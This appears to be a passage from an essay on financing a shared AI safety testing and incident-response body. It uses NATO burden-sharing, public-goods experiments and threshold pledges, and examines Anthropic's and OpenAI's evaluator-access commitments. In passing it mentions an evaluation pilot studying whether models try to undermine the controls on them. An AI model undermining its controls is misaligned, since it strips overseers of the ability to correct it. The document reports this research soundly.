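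The alliance also has common budgets, which pay for shared needs such as command systems. *NATO's direct funding arrangements*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the headline budgets for 2024 at just under €3.8 billion. That was about 0.3% of the $1,341 billion that members spent on their own militaries in 2023.

NATO members divide the common budgets by a formula based on national income and several other factors, but bargaining can change the shares. In 2019, under pressure from President Trump, the members agreed to cut the American share from 22% to about 16% and raise Germany's from 14% to the same level, according to The Dispatch's *NATO's Funding, Explained*. Germany's economy is much smaller than America's, so the new shares did not follow income alone.

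NATO's national target for defence spending began as a guideline of 2% of GDP, which defence ministers agreed in 2006 and heads of government adopted at a summit in Wales in 2014. Three countries met it that year: the United States, the United Kingdom and Greece. Fox Business' *Which NATO countries are meeting the 2% defense spending commitment?* counts nine in 2020, six in 2021, seven in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 23 in 2024.

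In 2025, 28 NATO members spent at least 2% of GDP on defence, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre. Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell short, and Iceland has no armed forces. NATO estimates that only Slovenia will be below 2% in 2026, though its new government also plans to reach the target, according to a note in the same figures reported in iDNES.cz's *Česko letos splní dvouprocentní cíl výdajů na obranu, ukazují odhady NATO*.

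By then the allies had agreed, at The Hague in 2025, to a higher target of 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is to go on core defence, and up to 1.5% can go on related needs such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. They also agreed to submit annual plans and to review progress in 2029. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five allies will reach 3.5% in 2026 and 17 will reach 1.5%. ICDS points out that NATO's official figures do not cover the 1.5% target, so outsiders can't easily check the second projection.

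#### What raised the spending

NATO cannot fine members that miss the target, so fines don't explain the increase since 2014. People usually credit the benchmark itself, American pressure or the threat from Russia.

NATO's 2% benchmark did not achieve much by itself at first. In 2020, six years after the Wales summit, most allies still spent less than 2% of GDP on defence. The pandemic may have helped the nine that met the benchmark that year, because it shrank GDP and so raised the percentage without any extra spending.

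The evidence that the Russian threat raised spending is stronger. Haesebrouck (2022) compared the allies' budgets over the first five years after the summit and concluded that this threat was the most important incentive to spend more, while tight public finances held some countries back. Later figures are consistent with this. The number of allies at 2% more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Of the five countries above 3.5% in 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland all border Russia, while Greece does not.

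Researchers disagree more about whether American pressure raises allies' contributions. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' statements with allies' spending and found that criticism was "at best ineffective" and might harm burden-sharing in the long run. Public budgets, growth and unemployment predicted contributions better. But the study appeared before the Hague summit. Kiratli writes in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate* that leaders there accepted the 5% target largely to satisfy the United States.

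These findings are compatible if pressure can more easily get governments to sign a target than to spend the money. Spain, for example, negotiated an exemption from the 5% commitment, and The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reported that it had ruled out going beyond 2.1%. The United States has continued to press its allies. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* describes a June 2026 speech in which US defence secretary Pete Hegseth criticized allies without a credible plan and announced a six-month review of US forces.

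#### How allies reached 2% on paper

The benchmark probably influenced governments close to it. DW, the German broadcaster, listed ten countries filing figures between 2.00% and 2.05% for 2025. So many would be unlikely to fall in that range unless they were aiming for 2%.

At least three of DW's ten countries had not reached the 2% target. When NATO replaced planned spending with actual spending, Czechia's figure fell to 1.86%, Slovenia's to 1.57% and Albania's to 1.48%.

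Slovenia's dispute with NATO over its defence spending was partly about what counts as defence. The Croatian news site Dnevnik.hr's *Rutte žestoko udario po Sloveniji* reported that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had written to the Slovenian prime minister to dispute a reported figure of 2.01% of GDP. Excluding projects that NATO did not consider defence, the figure was about 1.6%, a difference of roughly €300 million. Slovenia replied that it defined security more broadly, to include energy, cybersecurity and military transport, and that other allies faced the same question. Italian politicians went further and proposed counting a $16 billion bridge to Sicily as military spending, according to Oxford Political Review's *What Gives?* (2025).

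A benchmark for AI developers, such as a percentage of research spending to devote to safety, would invite the same arguments about what counts. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers could be called a safety measure or an ordinary product feature. NATO counts police and coast guards only in proportion to the personnel who are trained and equipped as soldiers and could realistically deploy abroad. A safety benchmark could treat mixed cases similarly, counting half the salary of an engineer who spends half her time on safety. An independent reviewer would still have to check the time sheets and remove ineligible items, as NATO did with Slovenia's projects.

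Internal safety spending doesn't fund a response team, so contributors that adopt such a target should list their payment to the shared body as a separate figure.

### What to measure at AI companies

AI developers have no accepted equivalent of national income for setting shares. The four most obvious measures are the computing power a company uses to train its models, its revenue, its research spending, and the number of its models that the shared body tests.

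| Basis for payment | What it approximates | Can a shared body verify it today? | How a developer could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, and so some of the risk | Only with the developer's cooperation | Split training between models or companies |
| Revenue | Ability to pay | Yes for a listed company as a whole, but not for its AI business | Bundle AI into other products |
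| Research spending | Size of the development effort | Yes for a listed company as a whole, but not for its AI research | Relabel the work |
| Models tested | Use of the testing service | Yes, from the body's own records | Submit fewer models |

**Training compute** is the total number of calculations that a computer performs to train a model. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

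6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate leaves out later stages of training, which can require substantial computation.

Regulators already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither law uses compute to calculate a payment.

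A voluntary body would now find it hard to check how much computing power each developer uses for training. The leading developers mostly keep these figures secret for their newest models, and the body has no right to see what they tell regulators. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but usually not how much of that time went into training. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to confirm even its chip use.

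A compute charge should also cover a developer's total compute for the year. Two models of the size described above would together use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, although neither reaches the EU threshold. Even then, the charge would miss some of the risk, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A developer that uses ten times as much compute as its rival also isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, so a strictly proportional charge would be difficult to defend.

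**Revenue** is easier to check. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia publish audited accounts, and a private developer could confidentially give the shared body a figure signed by its auditor.

The harder question is which revenue to count. Imagine two companies that must raise $20 million between them. One earns $200 billion a year, including $10 billion from AI, and the other earns $10 billion, all from AI. If they pay in proportion to total revenue, the larger company owes about $19 million. If they pay in proportion to AI revenue, each owes $10 million. The larger company would prefer to count only AI revenue, but it sells AI inside search engines and office software and has to decide how much of the revenue from those products to attribute to AI.

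Basing contributions on revenue can also undercharge developers that give their models away. A company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download might earn little from it directly and so pay little, even if the model causes many of the incidents that the service handles. A minimum fee for every developer whose models exceed a certain level of capability would partly solve this problem.

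**Research spending** has the same accounting weakness, since listed companies report a total for research and development without separating out AI. Using it could also discourage companies from hiring safety researchers, because each hire would increase what they owe. The fundraiser could exempt safety research, but every developer would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work. New companies would also object, because they often spend heavily for years before they earn much.

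**The number of models tested** is the only measure that the shared body can fully verify on its own. It works for dividing the cost of testing but not the cost of incident response, because a developer whose models were never tested may need the response team most. Charging per test could also discourage testing. An annual fee that covers a reasonable number of tests would avoid this.

Broad bands of AI revenue are probably the most practical choice for a body starting now. Suppose the service needs $20 million a year from ten companies. The three with the most AI revenue could pay $4 million each, the next three $2 million each, and the remaining four $500,000 each. An auditor would only have to confirm each company's band, which is less sensitive than its exact revenue.

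Bands give companies near a boundary a reason to stay below it, as the 2% target gave governments a reason to report 2.01%. The incentive here is small. If the top band began at $10 billion of AI revenue, a company would be unlikely to turn away sales to save $2 million, though it might avoid counting a sale as AI revenue when the classification was open to interpretation.

Governments need a separate calculation, because dividing costs on a single scale of national income and company revenue would make almost any company's share negligible. The contributors could first agree how much of the budget each group will cover, then use the UN percentages for the governments and the revenue bands for the companies. No formula settles the split between the two groups. Governments will argue that developers create the risk, and developers will argue that taxes should pay for protecting the public.

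The fundraiser still has to compare the first figure, whatever its basis, with what each contributor would accept. If a company in the middle band values the service at $1.5 million, it will refuse to pay $2 million, however carefully the auditor has checked its revenue. A discount for one company would lead others to ask for the same, so the fundraiser would do better to lower the fee for the whole band and look for the difference elsewhere.

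## Making pledges depend on what others give

The $46 million offer to A works only if one refusal would cancel the whole request. Without that condition, B would keep its money, because the others would still pay for a service almost as large. A fundraiser can write the condition into the pledges so that each party pays only if the others do. In experiments, many people roughly match their giving to what others give, even without a contract.

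### How people respond to other people's contributions

The standard test comes from *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), which put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The group earned 1.6 tokens in total but the giver lost 0.6, so a student who cared only about money would give nothing.

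Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a schedule of what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters used one randomly chosen student's schedule and the other three students' single contributions, so both answers could cost real money.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. About 14% raised their contribution until the others were giving around half of their tokens and then lowered it, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional Cooperation* (2018) reviewed 17 replications and found a somewhat more cooperative mix, with about three-fifths conditional cooperators and one-fifth free-riders.

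Most conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment gave a little less than the average of the others. This helps explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays the game repeatedly. Suppose everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. A group that starts at 10 tokens each will give about 3.3 tokens each after five more rounds, even though no one is an outright free-rider. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) compared students' schedules with their behaviour over ten rounds and concluded that this imperfect matching causes much of the decline.

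Punishment can reverse the decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let students see one another's contributions and then pay to reduce someone else's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose until most members were giving everything they had. But when Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), people in some cities often punished the generous members, which wiped out much of the gain.

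Talking also helps people cooperate, even when nobody can enforce their promises. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined many experiments and found a large average effect, which was larger for conversation in person than for written messages. Antitrust law limits how freely AI developers can talk to each other. A neutral host can pass written messages between them, but this would probably help less than talking in person.

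### From students to companies and governments

These experiments involve small sums and people who decide alone. In a company, lawyers, a finance department and perhaps a board review a contribution, and groups may decide differently from individuals. Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed experiments on games of this kind and found that groups cooperated with other groups less than individuals cooperated with individuals.

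Other evidence is more encouraging. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) found that chief executives in Costa Rica's coffee industry were more trusting and more trustworthy than students in the same game. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) found that, among groups sharing forests in Ethiopia, those with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because their members spent more time on patrol. But these villagers could watch one another, which AI developers mostly can't do.

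The percentages are therefore of little use for predicting what companies will do, and a fundraiser with ten candidates can't assume that six will give more if the others do. The dislike of paying while a rival doesn't probably does carry over to companies, since a finance director can object to that as easily as a student can. A written condition that others must pay too removes this objection, and it also works on a company that cares only about its own costs.

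### Threshold pledges

A threshold pledge falls due only if total pledges reach a stated sum. If they don't, nobody pays, and the organiser returns any money it already holds. Suppose the organiser asks A to E for their shares of $100 million a year, including $22.5 million from B. B's decision depends on what happens if it refuses.

| If B refuses | What B's payment adds to its benefit ($ million) | B's net gain from paying 22.5 ($ million) |
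|---|---|---|
| The other 77.5 arrives anyway | 6.4 | −16.1 |
| The request fails and A pays for a service of 40 | 22.9 | 0.4 |

The threshold makes B's payment decisive, because B now compares a $100 million service with a $40 million one, rather than with a $77.5 million one that would be nearly as good.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed this arrangement for contributors who know how much each of them values the good. They proved that the group will provide the good whenever it is worth its cost, as long as nobody chooses a contribution when another would never be worse for them and would sometimes be better. Without the refund, contributors could lose their money when others gave too little.

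In laboratory experiments, groups with refunds often reach the threshold, but not always. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) combined earlier experiments and found that groups succeed more often when the good is worth much more to them than the threshold. The most that A to E would each pay adds up to about $132 million, against a threshold of $100 million. That leaves some room for bargaining, but the workable offer would put four of them close to their limits.

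#### When nobody wants to pledge first

A threshold also creates a second stable outcome, in which nobody pledges. If B expects D to refuse, B's pledge can't change anything, so B has no reason to seek board approval for it. C may reason the same way about B, and all five could end up pledging nothing even if they all prefer the larger service.

*The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposed, as a remedy, paying a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. Suppose a philanthropist guarantees a $100,000 bonus to each of the five that pledges. By pledging, B gains $0.4 million if the other four have pledged and $100,000 if any of them has refused. B gains nothing by refusing in either case, so it does better to pledge and doesn't need to guess what the others will do. If all five reason this way, the philanthropist pays nothing,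 but if one refuses anyway, the bonuses cost $400,000.

A larger bonus can backfire. D gains only about $160,000 if the request succeeds on the terms of the workable offer, so with a bonus of $500,000 it would pledge and then hope that someone else refused. It might even encourage a refusal. The organiser should keep the bonus below the smallest gain that any contributor expects from success, which is hard if it doesn't know their stakes.

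Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses in the laboratory. The bonuses could raise the rate of successful campaigns by half or more, and offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. Early bonuses would suit a shared safety body, since a few early contributors could help persuade the rest. But the organiser has to find someone to guarantee the bonuses before it has raised any other money.

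#### When the organiser wouldn't really cancel

Suppose A, B, C and E have pledged a total of $91 million, and D refuses to pledge its $9 million share. If the organiser keeps its word and cancels, the service shrinks to $40 million, and A ends up about $27 million worse off than if the four had gone ahead without D. B, C and E would slightly prefer cancellation, because their shares were already close to their limits and the service would be smaller without D's money. But going ahead would leave the three only about $3.9 million worse off in total than cancelling. A could cover $4 million of their payments and still be about $23 million better off than under cancellation. A would press the organiser to drop the condition on those terms, and the organiser would very likely agree.

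D can work this out in advance. A $91 million service is worth only about $0.9 million less to D than a $100 million one, so refusing leaves D more than $8 million better off. E has the same stake and can make the same calculation. If both refuse, the total falls to $82 million, and A has to take over more than $7 million of B's and C's payments to keep them in.

An organiser can make cancellation more believable by giving up control of the signed pledges, for example by depositing them with a bank or law firm with instructions to return them if the total is short on a fixed date. This isn't complete protection, because the contributors could still sign new pledges for a smaller service afterwards. But each would need a second round of approvals, and some might use the delay to withdraw.

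It also helps if a smaller sum really can't buy a useful service. To keep two responders on duty at all hours, a team has to cover 336 hours a week, which takes about ten people working 35 hours each. Nine people would leave gaps. If the organiser's plan shows that the last contribution pays for the tenth person, contributors have some reason to believe that the service won't go ahead without them. A plan in which every extra dollar makes the service slightly better gives them no such reason.

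Lowering the threshold to $91 million, so that one small refusal doesn't void the other pledges, brings back the original problem, because D and E would each hope to be the one whose contribution wasn't needed. But requiring every pledge gives the last contributor a great deal of power. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after ratification by industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with about 36%, declined to ratify, the treaty couldn't reach the threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and many observers linked the two.

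The last large developer to sign could put the same pressure on a safety body. The body will do better if it names the few contributors whose signatures it needs, publishes the same terms for all of them, and refuses to change those terms for the last one.

### When falling short brings disaster

In the running example the threshold is a term in a contract, but sometimes it is a physical fact, and no organiser can waive the loss if the group falls short. *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008) studied this case with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it.

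The experimenters varied the chance of that loss among three sets of ten groups.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What a student could expect to keep if nobody gave | Average total raised | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

A student who gave a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. At a 90% risk, that was five times what they could expect to keep if nobody gave, yet half of the groups still fell short. So persuading contributors that the danger is serious isn't enough. They also have to coordinate, and the students in this experiment couldn't talk to each other.

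In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), participants in groups of ten made proposals and non-binding pledges before they contributed. Everyone would lose €15 if their group gave too few tokens. When participants knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, groups gave so little that the loss was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation much less.

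When the threshold is known, a person's last token can prevent disaster, but when it is uncertain, each extra token lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That reduction is worth around 15 cents to the person who gives the token, while the more expensive tokens cost €1, so the group faces the ordinary free-rider problem again.

Nobody knows how much spending on testing or incident response would prevent an AI catastrophe, so AI safety looks much more like the second case. A fundraiser who asks companies for "enough" preparedness is asking them to meet a target that nobody can specify. It is better to ask for something countable, such as ten responders by a certain date, even though the choice of ten is partly a matter of judgement.

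### Matching and seed money

A match adds a fixed amount for each dollar that someone else gives. In the running example, B gives nothing at first because one more dollar of spending is worth only 62.5 cents to it. If a donor adds m dollars to each of B's, B's dollar buys 1 + m dollars of service, and B gains from giving when

0.625 × (1 + m) > 1.

This requires a match of more than 60 cents on the dollar.

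The effect of a match depends on who can claim it and how A responds. The table compares several offers, assuming that each actor then chooses its own payment separately.

| Offer | A pays | B pays | Outside donor pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A plain grant of 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| $1 from outside for each dollar that anyone gives | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| $1 from outside for each dollar that anyone except A gives | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
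| A promises 40, plus $1 for each dollar that the others give | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |

All figures are in millions of dollars a year, and C, D and E pay nothing in any row.

A plain grant of $40 million only replaces A's money. The same $40 million doubles the service if the donor offers it as a match, because A loses a matched dollar for every dollar it withholds. An offer that excludes A lets A stop paying, though it may seem fairer because A already pays. The arrangement in the last row needs no outside donor. It leaves A about $3.9 million better off than with no offer, and B about $0.6 million better off, but only if A binds itself to paying the first $40 million. Otherwise A would cut that payment once B's money arrived.

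#### Results from mail appeals

Field experiments on charities suggest that donors give more when their gifts are matched, but that a larger match adds little. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to about 50,000 past donors of an American non-profit. Some letters offered to add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar given, and others offered no match. Offering a match raised revenue per letter by 19% and the probability of a gift by 22%. The $3 match worked no better than the $1 match.

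The formula for B instead predicts no response to a match below 60 cents and a growing response above it. People who send $50 to a cause probably don't calculate the value of another dollar to themselves. They may take the match as a sign that someone well informed believes in the charity, or as a reason to give now instead of later. A developer's finance department is more likely to make that calculation, so the size of a match could matter more to it.

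Seed money is a gift that the organiser announces before asking others. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for computers at a university research centre. They told different households that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost of a computer. Contributions were nearly six times as high at 67% as at 10%. Promising to refund gifts if the appeal failed had a much smaller effect, mainly by making the average gift somewhat larger.

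This finding is compatible with crowding-out, though it looks like the opposite. A computer has a fixed price, so a household that heard of a 67% start could believe that the appeal would succeed and that its own gift would help complete the purchase. An earlier gift to a service that can always use more money gives other donors no such assurance. That is another reason for a leading contributor to pay for one definite part of a response team and leave the rest open.

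#### The American limit on payments to the Global Fund

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, mostly with money from governments. A 2003 US law capped the American contribution at one third of the total. When the cap is limiting the US contribution, each extra dollar from other donors releases another 50 cents from the United States. In 2004 the United States held back part of its money because of the cap.

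The cap can also make a large pledge partly hypothetical. For the three years from 2023, the United States pledged up to $6 billion, but releasing the full amount required $12 billion from other donors. The Fund announced a total of about $15.7 billion, including the full American pledge, so the others had promised about $9.7 billion, enough to release less than $5 billion of the American money.

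It is hard to say how much the cap has raised, because other governments have their own reasons to give and no similar fund without a cap offers a clean comparison. A match of 50 cents would be too small to change B's decision, though a government with a larger stake might respond to it. The cap lets American officials make a precise request of other donors and assure Congress that the United States won't pay for everyone. A large developer could use the same formula by promising to cover up to a third of a response team's budget. If the others then paid too little, the team would lose the developer's money as well as theirs, so the organiser should first secure enough unconditional money to keep a small team employed.

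### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's promise to match

AI developers have begun to respond to one another's safety commitments, although more with access and time than with money. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this at once. He made no such commitment on the next step in his plan, common limits on the pace of AI progress, which he said would need industry-wide coordination and some government help.

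The difference makes commercial sense. A developer that admits evaluators while its rivals don't bears some cost and some risk of leaks but can keep training models, whereas one that slows down alone may lose its customers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's offer worked like seed money, at least in that a rival promised to follow. But neither chief executive had settled what employee-like access would include.

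Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

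#### What Anthropic provided

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the promised access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

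Accenture is a less independent choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

On November 5, METR published its first assessment under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. So even the company that made the first offer has limited what outsiders can learn from it.

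#### What OpenAI provided

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, with access limited to agreed subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour.

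Several researchers said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the approved list.

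Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made similar criticisms and noted that OpenAI describes METR's task as narrower than what METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the point about METR rests on OpenAI's own footnote. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the four pilots but observed that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Amodei had made such checks the evaluators' main purpose.

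OpenAI has thus matched part of Anthropic's offer, in a shorter and more restricted form. This resembles the students who gave a little less than the others, although we can't tell from one case whether OpenAI had the same motive. It also isn't clear that Anthropic's example caused OpenAI to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's announcement connected the programme to the White House Accord. The company was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack.

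Amodei (2026) believes that example has a strong effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. If he is right, the effect depends on rivals wanting the same staff. For a contribution to a response team to have the same effect, it would have to be visible enough for job candidates to care about it.

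A promise to match needs a unit that both sides can count. The term "employee-like access" leaves each company to decide when it has done enough. Anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had matched Anthropic if the promise had specified six evaluators for a year, with access to the internal messaging system and no company approval of their reports.

### Pausing only while ahead

Anthropic had earlier moved in the opposite direction on a more demanding promise. From 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 a new version of the policy dropped that commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. City AM's *Anthropic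 ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported more broadly that Anthropic wouldn't pause if it believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In its policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is serious because a developer that stops while the others continue bears the whole commercial loss and removes only its own part of the danger.

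But the new condition gives other developers no reason to join. If three developers adopted the same rule, and each believed that at least one of the others was as advanced as it was, none would pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Under a threshold pledge, each would promise to pause if the other two did, so none would fall behind the others by keeping its word. Anthropic's rule excuses it from pausing when rivals go ahead, without committing it to anything if they agree to stop.

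*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, describes a June 2026 pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger dismissed it as a promise the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Any pledge that requires everyone to take part has this weakness. A narrower condition, such as a pause by the two or three companies with models of similar ability, would be easier to meet, although a company outside the agreement could then catch up.

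A conditional pledge also does nothing to persuade a party that doesn't want the shared result. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first and partly because of the benefits he expects. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Making a pause conditional on others joining can address Amodei's objection if he opposes only pausing alone, but not if he would also oppose a universal pause.

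The change of policy may also have made later coordination among developers and governments harder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that it did, because Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but credits the company for announcing the change in advance. A developer that had stated its condition in 2023 would have made a weaker promise, but one it could have kept.

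In November, Anthropic slowed down somewhat without waiting for its rivals. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, which is different from a delay.

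A rival that wanted to match Anthropic's six-week delay would struggle to confirm it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Pledges of money are much easier to make conditional, because a bank can confirm that the money has arrived. A developer in the top fee band could promise $4 million a year for three years, on condition that two other companies in that band sign the same promise by June 30. If each waited to see the others' signatures, none would sign, so each should give its signed pledge separately to a law firm, which would release the pledges together if it received all three by the deadline and otherwise return them.

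## Deciding what counts as a contribution and who controls it

A developer that has promised $4 million a year may offer to pay part of it in computing credits or engineers' time. The organiser then has to decide how much of the pledge each offer covers and who directs how the credits or time are used. A company keeps much of the control it seemed to give up if it can steer its own contribution or withdraw it when it dislikes a finding.

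### Money, computing power, staff, access and data

| Contribution | Cost to the giver | How to value it | Dependence it creates | Can the giver withdraw it in a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Its face value | Face value | Salaries depend on the next payment | Future payments only |
| Computing credits | Little if the machines are idle, a lot if they are scarce | What the body would otherwise have spent | Tools may run on only one company's cloud | Yes, if any are unused |
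| Seconded staff | Pay, and delayed work at home | Cost of hiring someone for the same job | Skills leave with the person | Yes, by recalling them |
| Access to models | Staff time and the risk of leaks | No dollar value | Nobody else can supply it | Yes, within minutes |
| Incident data | Legal and reputational risk | No dollar value | The body sees only what members report | Future reports only |

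Cash is the most useful contribution because the body can spend it on almost anything it needs, but it can stop without warning. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes a research fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support.

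Computing credits are easy to overvalue. Suppose a cloud company lends a shared body 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At a list price of $3 per chip-hour, the company will want credit for $2.16 million. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the loan may cost the company only 50 cents per chip-hour, or $360,000. If the body had planned to rent 200 chips at list price for those 30 days, the loan saves it $432,000, and it should credit the company with that amount.

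The plan has to include enough computing power for a fair test. The Paris Peace Forum points out that a model's measured ability at cyberattacks keeps rising as an evaluator uses more computing power, so a tester with too little will understate the danger.

Credits also can't pay salaries. If a response team has a budget of $20 million, $14 million of it for salaries, and contributors cover half the budget with credits, the team has $10 million in cash and is $4 million short on salaries. The organiser should first work out how much cash it needs, then cap other contributions at the rest of the budget. The United States had a similar problem in the Gulf War, when Germany offered ammunition that the Pentagon no longer wanted.

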